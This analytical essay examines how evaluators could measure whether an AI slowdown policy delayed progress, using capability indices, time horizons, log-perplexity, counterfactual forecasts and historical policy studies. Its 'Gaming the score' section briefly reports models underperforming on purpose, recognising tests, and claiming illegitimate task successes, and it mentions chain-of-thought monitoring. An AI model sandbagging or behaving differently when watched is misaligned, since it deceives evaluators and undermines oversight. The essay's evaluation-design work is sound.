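A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) scores 50% on it, and the slope (α) determines how quickly scores rise beyond that point. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

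Benchmarks can be placed on the same scale when they have models in common. Suppose two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy one, model B scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one, and model C scores 88% on the hard one. Since σ(2) is 0.88, B is two units above A, and C is two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, even though they never took the same test.

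The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1, and the published index rescales this to more convenient numbers. On the original scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's more recent estimate for the published index is 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

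Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months and 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months, which is close to METR's figure. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because companies train for many of the skills that both measures test.

Benchmarks saturate as models approach full marks. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and improving by one unit raises its score to 73%. If the model starts four units above the difficulty, the same improvement raises its score from 98.2% to 99.3%, a gain that a few errors in the answer key could hide. If most benchmarks in the index are saturated, the best models bunch together near the top and progress seems to slow only because the tests are too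 easy.

Adding harder benchmarks fixes this but introduces other errors. Few models do well on a new benchmark, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, so the first models to succeed on one may get scores that are too high. Because the method estimates model scores and benchmark difficulty together, a new benchmark can also change the scores of old models. For a slowdown lasting a year, evaluators would do best to choose the benchmarks beforehand, include several on which the leading model scores well under 50%, and test the old models on any benchmarks they add later.

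The index also assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a benchmark for identifying where photographs were taken, while Gemini models showed the reverse. A company that moved its effort from coding to less commonly tested skills could therefore seem to slow down. High scores also don't guarantee good performance on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

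Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any capability scale can support claims about how fast AI is advancing. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that a point on the ECI, or a doubling of the time horizon, always represents the same gain in capability. If Lewis is right, a higher score can show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

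This objection applies less to delay than to the growth rate. To find that a 100-hour horizon arrived six months late, a judge only has to know that 100 hours means the same thing with the policy as without it. But nobody can observe when that horizon would have arrived without the policy, so forecasters estimate the date by extending a trend. The objection applies to that estimate, because a trend that is straight on one scale may be curved on another.

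### Log-perplexity

The third measure comes from pretraining, the text-prediction stage of training. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the log-perplexity is their average, 0.77. A perfect predictor would score 0. Researchers use text that they have kept out of training, since a model could simply memorise anything it had seen.

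In a November 2026 post for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki published log-perplexity figures for several of the company's models. On OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, then GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and a model at 0.8 about 45%.

Pachocki argues that these seemingly small steps bring new abilities that nobody trained for directly. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be, and he thinks safety tests for such models will work less well than today's tests.

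He therefore proposes that companies agree on common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross the first until they reach a specific safety milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (having people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour). Further limits would follow. Unlike a threshold based on benchmarks, such a limit could apply before anyone knew what the next model could do, and while the model was still in training, when companies would lose the least by stopping.

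Pachocki concedes that log-perplexity has four weaknesses as a measure. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their figures aren't comparable. Log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It doesn't reflect advances made outside pretraining, such as reasoning in writing, which greatly improve a model without lowering its log-perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, given that text is partly unpredictable.

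The unknown floor makes it harder to judge whether progress has slowed. Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 0.60. Reducing the error from 0.80 to 0.70 halves the avoidable error, and so does reducing it from 0.70 to 0.65. If the two are equal advances, the measured improvement halves from the first to the second even though progress hasn't slowed.

Capability gains from outside pretraining have already been large. Zvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because most of the company's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. Meanwhile, METR's estimate of the time horizon rose about sixtyfold, from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2. Judged by log-perplexity, a slowdown policy in force over those years would have looked very successful despite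 this growth.

Zvi also questions how much log-perplexity had to do with the breakthrough in mathematics, since everything about the models was improving at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out text.

Scores per token are also hard to compare between models because tokenizers, the programs that split the text, can produce pieces of different lengths, and longer pieces are harder to guess. If one model scores 0.80 with tokens averaging four bytes and another scores 0.95 with tokens averaging five, the second looks worse, but it does better per byte, at about 0.27 bits against 0.29. Microsoft could avoid the problem because it used OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819.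 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that other companies may need to report bits per byte and will need a different test text.

These objections rule out log-perplexity as the only test of a slowdown. They matter much less when it is used as a check on pretraining within a single company, which can keep the tokenizer and the text the same from one model to the next.

### Why internal models have to count

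METR's public chart covers models that people outside the companies can use, and METR doesn't promise to include all of them. Companies have better models internally. In Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford notes that the recent acceleration is visible only when internal models are included. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that when METR studied Anthropic's progress, one of its main pieces of evidence was a set of scores that included three internal models better than any public one.

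Suppose a company normally releases each model three months after finishing it, but waits six months under a slowdown policy. The public record then shows a three-month delay, even though research has continued at full speed. When the policy ends, the company can release its backlog, and the public record then shows a burst of progress that happened earlier. A judge therefore needs the score of each important internal model and the date its training finished. If a company improves one model continuously, evaluators could instead test whatever version its researchers are using on a fixed day each month.

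### Gaming the score

Companies usually want high scores, but under a limit on capability they would want low ones, and it is easier to do badly on purpose than to do well. Scores also depend on the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts, even when everyone is trying to get the model's best performance. When METR changed this software in January, its time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78. A company that wanted a lower score could supply clumsy tools or allow too little computing time.

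A company could get around a limit on log-perplexity by stopping pretraining just above the limit and using the remaining compute for post-training, which the measure misses. If the test text is code, the company could also leave much of the code out of pretraining and train the model on it later. An ECI limit would give companies a reason to neglect the benchmarks in the index and improve their models at other tasks.

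Models can distort the results even if the company does nothing to influence them. Metavert reports that on METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. An evaluator who counted those successes would overstate the time horizon. Models may also underperform on purpose, a worry Zvi raises in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, where he notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than the model before it.

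Private tests stop companies from training on the answers. METR keeps some tasks private and requires anyone running an outside model on them to retain no data. For log-perplexity, an evaluator could use text written after the newest model finished training and score the older models on it as well. But a company can still make its model underperform on a test the company has never seen. To catch that, evaluators need to compare the score with what the company's own staff do with the model. If a model fails four-hour tasks for METR but completes them every day for the company's researchers, the model or somebody else is probably concealing what it can do. Using several measures also helps, including at least one that the rule doesn't mention.

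Such comparisons require access, which companies can currently refuse. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that groups like METR depend on company policy for this access. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

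A slowdown agreement could require much less than that study did. It would need a few scores and dates for each model, but not the methods behind the scores, and a guarantee that evaluators may publish this information. OpenAI's decision to release its log-perplexity figures suggests that a company can tolerate this much disclosure. Listed companies may still have trouble with when they can publish. Zvi thinks securities law could make it hard for Anthropic to publish comparable figures before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market flotation ends.

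### Which measure suits which slowdown

| Kind of slowdown | Main measure | What to check alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on frontier training | Log-perplexity of any new internal model, on text the company has not seen | Time horizon, since better tools can still improve existing models |
| Limit on post-training | Time horizon of internal models | ECI, in case the gains move to skills outside software |
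| Cap on research compute | ECI of internal models | Log-perplexity and time horizon, to find which stage of training slowed |
| Waiting period before a model may help with AI research | Time horizon of internal models | Success rates on the company's own research tasks |
| Capability threshold | The score named in the rule, from private tests | A measure the rule does not mention |
| Delayed release | ECI or time horizon of public models, by release date | The same measure for internal models, by the date training finished |

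## Estimating what would have happened without the policy

To judge a slowdown, an evaluator has to compare the progress companies made with the progress they would have made without the policy. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so the evaluator has to estimate it, even with a perfect measure of capability.

A slowdown in AI progress after a policy begins doesn't show that the policy worked. Companies may have run short of chips, exhausted a productive idea, or slowed down for fear of lawsuits, which is the selfish motive David Sacks pointed out. Two disappointing models in a row can also be mistaken for a lasting slowdown.

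Steady growth doesn't show that a policy failed, either. Suppose a company's best model gained 15 points on a capability index one year and would have gained 30 the next. A policy that holds the second gain to 15 has halved the pace, but the chart will show a straight line and critics will say that nothing changed. Such an acceleration is realistic, since the pace of progress at one leading company seems to have roughly doubled within a year.

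### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Most of the evidence they could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

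METR's estimate depends on how it does the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reasonable alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure is lower either because Anthropic's early scores understated its models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

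These differences matter a great deal for judging a slowdown. If a policy had begun in October 2025 and kept Anthropic at its old pace for a year, the slowdown factor would equal the acceleration the policy prevented, and the delay would be D × (1 − 1/k).

| Pace without the policy, relative to the old pace | Source of the estimate | Delay after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 months |
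| 1.4 | METR's analysis of all developers' models | 3.4 months |
| 1.5 | Bottom of METR's confidence interval | 4.0 months |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 5.7 months |
| 2.8 | Top of METR's confidence interval | 7.7 months |

The same observed scores could therefore mean a delay of one month or almost eight. If success required a delay of at least four months, whether the policy had succeeded would depend on the choice of baseline.

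The largest dispute is over whether Anthropic's scores show a steeper trend or a single jump. Rodriguez reports Toby Ord's objection that Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain reduces the acceleration to about 1.4. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, and found a new slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the model, raised this to 1.69. A jump and a steeper slope look alike over a few months but give very different forecasts for the following year.

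Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were only the part Anthropic had let it publish. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, though it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% estimate is right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

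The timing fits, since Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at about the time the scores began to climb. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports that, in informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that staff answered with little effort, and that making one person faster doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

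A calculation by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, suggests that the polls and the scores could still be consistent. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that, if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes labour (L) and compute for experiments (C). If the two matter equally, research output is proportional to √(L × C), so tripling output with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Doubling overall progress would then take four to nine times the labour, or perhaps ten times, since researchers find the easiest improvements first. That is close to the 12 in the polls, but the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't show that AI did.

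nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Anthropic's models show a similar change about a year later. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, asks why the second change shouldn't have the same cause as the first, large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with automatic scoring), which simply arrived later at Anthropic. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. If nostalgebraist is right, a forecaster shouldn't expect the acceleration to compound as AI takes over more research.

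Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, among other evidence. One Anthropic researcher gave METR a favoured explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them as a way to avoid helping others go faster.

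That is a reasonable defence, but it makes a public baseline less reliable. Anthropic's earlier public estimate of the acceleration was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer unreleased models. METR also concluded that the company's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A forecast based only on public information would have set the baseline too low and given a slowdown too little credit. Halfway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capability and safety research. An evaluator judging a cap on research compute would need to know that division both before and after the policy.

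### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) addressed the choice of baseline more openly, using public data. It looked for acceleration by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems.

| Curve | Formula (y is the score, t is time) | Implied progress |
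|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump and a new constant pace |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a date the software chooses | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
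| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The pace itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested each curve on data that hadn't been used to fit it. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to results up to June 2024, predicted the scores of models released over the next six months, and recorded the errors. It then added one more observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. It chose the curve with the lowest root mean square error, a measure that penalises large misses heavily. To check how robust this choice was, Epoch AI reran the comparison with observations removed one at a time, or in blocks of 10% for daily data. It treated any curve that beat the chosen one in at least 5% of these reruns as a plausible alternative.

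The reasoning split did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, while a single straight line did best on WeirdML. On the first three, reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This acceleration dates from 2024, so it doesn't conflict with Epoch AI seeing no further speedup in its own tests in August 2026.

Several accelerating curves did almost as well as the best one, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. The three measures that showed acceleration also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and companies have trained hardest. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't targeted. The lack of acceleration there might mean the speedup is narrow, but WeirdML has only about a year of results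 from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

Another weakness of the reasoning split as a forecast is that it describes one change well but does not predict when the next will come. A forecaster using it in September 2025 would have extended Anthropic's existing trend line just before it became steeper.

Epoch AI tested forecasts of up to a year but ranked the curves mainly on those of up to six months. Judging a year-long policy requires a year-long forecast, and the curves diverge over time. Suppose the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months when a policy begins. One forecaster expects that pace to continue, which gives 3.3 doublings in the year. Another expects the pace to rise steadily until the horizon doubles every 2.4 months, which gives about 4.2. With the policy, the horizon doubles 2.5 times. On the first forecast, that growth would have taken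 nine months without the policy, so the delay is three months. On the second, it would have taken about 7.8 months, so the delay is just over four. If success requires a delay of at least four months, the policy succeeds only on the second forecast, even though both forecasts fit the past.

The remedy is to choose the forecast before the policy begins. An evaluator could run Epoch AI's procedure on the last day before a slowdown, using internal models as well as public ones, and publish every plausible curve. The policy would clearly pass if it caused enough delay measured against all of the curves, and clearly fail if it did so against none. Otherwise, the evaluator should report the result as uncertain.

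### How long a slowdown takes to show up

Even if everyone agrees on the forecast, a few models provide little evidence about a trend. Suppose a company finishes one model a month, and each model's measured time horizon is typically 0.7 doublings above or below the true trend. A typical measurement is then too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6.

An evaluator fits a straight line to n models. The uncertainty of the slope depends on the scatter and on how widely the models are spread in time. For months numbered 1 to n, the squared distances from the middle month add up to (n³ − n)/12, so the standard error of the slope is

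SE = 0.7 / √((n³ − n)/12)

With six models, (216 − 6)/12 is 17.5, whose square root is 4.18, so the standard error is 0.7/4.18, or 0.167 doublings a month. With twelve, it is 0.7/11.96, or 0.059. Doubling the number of models cuts the error by almost two-thirds because the added models also extend the period covered.

Kinniment and colleagues report a recent doubling time of 3.6 months, which means the horizon grows by 0.278 doublings a month. A policy that halved this rate would lower it by 0.139 doublings a month. That drop is about 0.8 standard errors after six models and 2.4 after twelve. Statisticians usually want about two standard errors before they rule out chance.

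| Models since the policy began | Effect of halving the pace, in standard errors | Chance of a statistically significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.8 | 13% |
| 9 | 1.5 | 34% |
| 12 | 2.4 | 66% |
| 14 | 3.0 | 85% |

After six months, an evaluator would usually fail to detect a policy that had halved the speed of AI progress. The same data could hardly rule out a complete halt either, because half speed is as far from zero as it is from full speed. An 80% chance of detecting a 10% slowdown would require about 40 monthly models, or more than three years of data. The measured trend alone is unlikely to support a claim made after three months that a slowdown has succeeded or failed.

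An evaluator who trusts the forecast can do better by measuring how far the models have fallen below it than by estimating a new slope. For a half-speed policy with a forecast of tenfold growth and a pass mark of 4.6-fold, one measurement at the end of the year would have about a 79% chance of correctly passing the policy and about a 6% chance of passing one that did nothing. These figures assume the starting level is known exactly. The method works only if the forecast is right, and an unnoticed acceleration could make a successful policy look useless.

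The example assumes that the evaluator knows the old trend exactly. If that trend were also estimated from twelve monthly models with the same scatter, the effect after a year would fall from 2.4 standard errors to about 1.7, and the chance of detecting it from 66% to 39%. The example also treats each model as independent evidence. dprkay suspects that two of Anthropic's unreleased models are versions of models the company has already released, built on the same pretraining. If so, models with the same pretraining would probably fall above or below the trend together, and counting them separately would make the trend look more certain than it is.

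The scatter of 0.7 is an assumption, and real errors may not stay the same size. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human task times widened the confidence intervals for individual horizons by 14%, and that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve, which Fithian showed for short tasks, so the slope of a trend can change without any policy. The example also leaves out one-off jumps from large training runs and any lag before a policy takes effect.

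Companies finish models irregularly, and a slowdown may reduce the number they finish, which would leave an evaluator with less data when it is most useful. Monthly tests of whatever version a company's researchers are using would help, although successive versions of one model would be far from independent. Combining results from several companies would add more information if they were subject to the same policy.

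### Comparing places with and without a policy

Evaluators elsewhere use several methods to separate a policy's effect from everything else. An interrupted time series is the simplest, because it needs data from only one place. The evaluator fits

score = a + bt + cP + dP(t − T)

where T is the date the policy began and P is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. The old trend is b, c is any sudden jump, and d is the change in slope. METR's comparison of Anthropic before and after October 2025 works much the same way, and the argument over Mythos is about whether to include c.

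This method attributes any change that occurs when the policy takes effect to the policy itself. If Anthropic had adopted a strict new safety rule in October 2025, a careless evaluator would have concluded that the rule nearly doubled the pace of progress.

A difference-in-differences study guards against this by using a comparison group that isn't subject to the policy. Suppose a restricted company speeds up from 15 index points a year to 18, while similar unrestricted companies speed up from 15 to 24. The restricted company's pace rose by 3 and the others' by 9, so the policy's estimated effect is 3 − 9, or minus 6 points a year. The policy worked even though the restricted company's progress accelerated. Economists used this design to study Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, which affected programmers in Italy but not in neighbouring countries.

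The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. AI companies violate this assumption badly. If OpenAI accelerated in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, using OpenAI as the comparison for a policy at Anthropic would confuse the effect of the policy with the difference in timing.

The synthetic control method builds a better comparison by combining several places without the policy. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used it in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010) to assess a tobacco tax and anti-smoking programme that California approved in 1988. No single state resembled California, but a weighted average of Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut closely matched its cigarette sales before the programme. By 2000, annual sales in California were about 26 packs a person lower than in this synthetic California. To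 check whether the difference could be chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the 38 other states in their comparison pool, as if that state had adopted the programme.

If the policy had no effect, California would have a 1 in 39 chance of showing the largest estimated effect when compared with 38 other states. In a study of one AI company with four comparable rivals, that chance could be no lower than 1 in 5, even if the match before the policy were perfect. There are too few frontier companies for this kind of evidence to be convincing on its own.

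The companies also affect one another by copying methods, hiring each other's staff and competing for the same chips. Suppose a policy slows one company by five points of progress a year, and its rival gains five by hiring the researchers who leave. A difference-in-differences study would estimate a slowdown of ten points, although the industry as a whole hadn't slowed. A study can also underestimate the policy's effect, because an unrestricted company may slow down too when it gets fewer ideas from a restricted rival. An international agreement that covered every frontier company would leave no comparison group.

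Randomly choosing who is subject to a restriction would solve the problem of timing, but this has proved difficult even in small experiments. In an early 2025 trial, METR (2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it made them faster. METR (2026) reported that when it repeated the trial later with better models, some developers refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 without it. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that gained most from AI, and METR concluded that the design had become unreliable.

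The early trial also shows why staff opinions are a poor substitute for a comparison group. When Anthropic used a staff survey in its February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer choices and question framing. A survey asking employees how much a slowdown has slowed them would raise the same problems, and the employees would also know which answer suited their employer.

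If a rule limits post-training but leaves pretraining alone, an evaluator can still check whether post-training progress slowed relative to pretraining at the same company. If countries adopt the same rule at different times, the evaluator can compare those that have started with those still waiting. Governments could make evaluation easier by starting a rule on a randomly chosen date, although companies that knew it was coming might rush to finish models first. Each of these comparisons is imperfect, but they are unlikely to share the same flaw.

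### The 2001 limits on stem-cell funding

Research on human embryonic stem cells had a better comparison group than AI does. These cells can develop into any tissue in the body, and scientists first isolated them in 1998. Creating a new line of cells usually meant destroying an embryo. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on lines that already existed. His administration said there were more than 60, but only about 21 became available to researchers. Scientists could still create and study newer lines with private or state money if they kept that work separate from federally funded research.

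In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) examined how much the policy had reduced American research. They compared how often scientists in the United States and scientists abroad cited the field's founding papers, since these citations indicate who is building on a discovery. Counting American papers before and after 2001 would have been little use, because the field was new and growing quickly everywhere.

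Research abroad showed how the field was growing without the American restrictions, but American biology might have been losing ground in general. To allow for that, Furman, Murray and Stern also followed RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Its key discovery also appeared in 1998, the field was similarly exciting, and Bush's policy didn't affect it. If American scientists fell behind in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the funding rule was the most likely reason.

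The numbers in this simplified example are invented. Before the rule, Americans and foreigners each publish 50 papers a year that build on the stem-cell discoveries. A few years later, foreigners publish 200 and Americans 125. In RNA interference, both groups have quadrupled their output over the same period, so the expected American figure in stem cells is also 200. American stem-cell output has grown to two and a half times its earlier level, but it is 37.5% below the expected figure.

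The actual estimate was similar, with American research on human embryonic stem cells falling 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the gap then narrowed. Scientists at elite American universities, who could more easily find other funding, led the recovery, along with Americans who had partners abroad. The restriction therefore held back research mainly at first, and it also changed who did the work.

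Countries such as Britain and Singapore actively supported stem-cell research. If American restrictions encouraged that support or led scientists to move there, the comparison group gained from the policy and the estimate is too large. Citations measure research activity, not discoveries, so a 35% fall in papers doesn't mean that a treatment arrives 35% later, especially if foreign laboratories make the discovery instead.

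For AI, the most useful part of the study is its design. It compared the restricted researchers with unrestricted researchers in the same field and with similar researchers in an unrestricted field. A slowdown confined to one country might allow similar comparisons, with foreign AI companies and with some other fast-growing kind of computing research. But stem-cell research took place in many laboratories, while frontier AI depends on a handful of companies, and the restricted ones could well be those setting the pace for everyone else.

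### China's one-child policy

China's population policy shows how widely experts can disagree about a counterfactual even when they agree on the history. In the early 1970s the government began its national "later, longer, fewer" campaign, which called for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. In 1980 it began limiting most couples to one child, though it soon allowed many exceptions, especially in the countryside. It enforced the limits with fines and, in many places, forced abortions and sterilisations. The policy lasted until the end of 2015, and officials credited it with preventing 400 million births.

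The official figure came from extending the high birth rates of the 1950s and 1960s into later decades and subtracting the actual births. This assumes Chinese families would have kept having children at about the same rate as they moved to cities, stayed in school longer and grew richer.

Whyte, Feng and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, reject both the estimate of births prevented and the claim that the policy prevented them. Chinese women had almost six children on average in 1970 and fewer than three by the end of the decade, so as much as three-quarters of the fall since 1970 happened before the one-child policy began. Fertility fluctuated during the 1980s instead of dropping sharply. Whyte, Feng and Cai attribute most of the later decline to economic development. Fertility also fell steeply in South Korea and Thailand, which never had a one-child rule.

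They accept that the state had an effect. In their account, the campaign of the 1970s was already coercive and caused much of the early fall. They object to crediting a policy that began in 1980 with preventing births that the earlier campaign, or ordinary social change, had already prevented.

Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, estimates how large China's population would have been if its fertility had followed the path of other countries. He criticizes others for dismissing the official estimate of the restrictions' effect without offering their own. Using Vietnam as the comparison, he finds that restrictions since the early 1970s had reduced China's population in 2015 by 360 million. Using 16 countries chosen by critics of the official estimate, he puts the reduction at 520 million, with about 400 million due to the one-child policy.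 He expects these figures to double by 2060, mainly because the people who were not born would have had children and grandchildren.

Part of the dispute comes from counting different things. The official figure is for prevented births, while Goodkind estimates the missing population, which includes the descendants that people who were never born would have had. His totals also begin with the 1970s campaign. But the 400 million figure for the one-child policy alone conflicts directly with the view of Whyte, Feng and Cai that development explains most of the decline after 1980.

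Each of Goodkind's comparisons has a flaw. Vietnam had its own two-child policy, so it doesn't show what would have happened without birth control, and using it probably understates the effect. The 16 countries partly avoid that problem, but China's economy grew much faster than most others. Rapid growth would probably have lowered China's fertility more than theirs, so using them probably overstates the effect.

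Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019) tried to choose the comparison less subjectively in *Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China*. They used the synthetic control method to build an artificial China from other countries' data. They found that the campaign of the 1970s greatly reduced fertility, but that the one-child policy added much less. If China had kept the milder restrictions and developed normally, they estimated, its fertility and population would have followed much the same path. This supports Whyte, Feng and Cai on the one-child policy, but also Goodkind's view that the Chinese state prevented a very large number of births. No method can fully solve the problem of choosing a comparison, though, because no country really resembled China.

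The choice of starting date could cause the same confusion over AI. Suppose companies slow down voluntarily in 2026 and a law requires them to keep the same pace from 2027. An evaluator who compares 2028 with a forecast made in 2025 will credit the law with the whole delay, including the part companies had already chosen. An evaluator who instead extends the slower 2026 trend will conclude that the law did nothing, even if competition would have ended the voluntary slowdown within months. To judge the law, an evaluator has to estimate how long the voluntary slowdown would have lasted without it. The best time to ask companies about their plans is before the law passes.

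## How large an effect each kind of measure should have

An evaluator can compare actual progress with a forecast of progress without the policy, but needs a model of what drives progress to predict how large the gap should be. If the model predicted a delay of two weeks and the evaluator finds one of six months, either something else caused most of the delay or the model is wrong. A prediction also shows in advance when a policy's effect would be too small for any test to detect.

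### When compute grows more slowly

The simplest model ties the time horizon directly to compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the observation that both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. They treat the horizon (Y) as depending on effective compute, which is training compute (C) multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms (A). If Y and compute both grow steadily, the relationship has to be a power law:

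Y = k × (A × C)^γ

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 10^0.45, or 2.8, times as long. Written as growth rates, the same equation is

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

The next step is to explain the growth of A. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute (X). Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard formula from the economics of research:

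growth of A = constant × X^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much extra experiment compute helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. For A to grow at a steady rate, X^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. The growth rate of X times λ must then equal the growth rate of A times β, so A grows at λ/β times the rate of X.

Finally, suppose companies split their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. C and X then both grow at the same rate as the total, and

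growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Everything before the last term is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to 7.2 months, after an adjustment period that Whitfill and colleagues expect to last some months.

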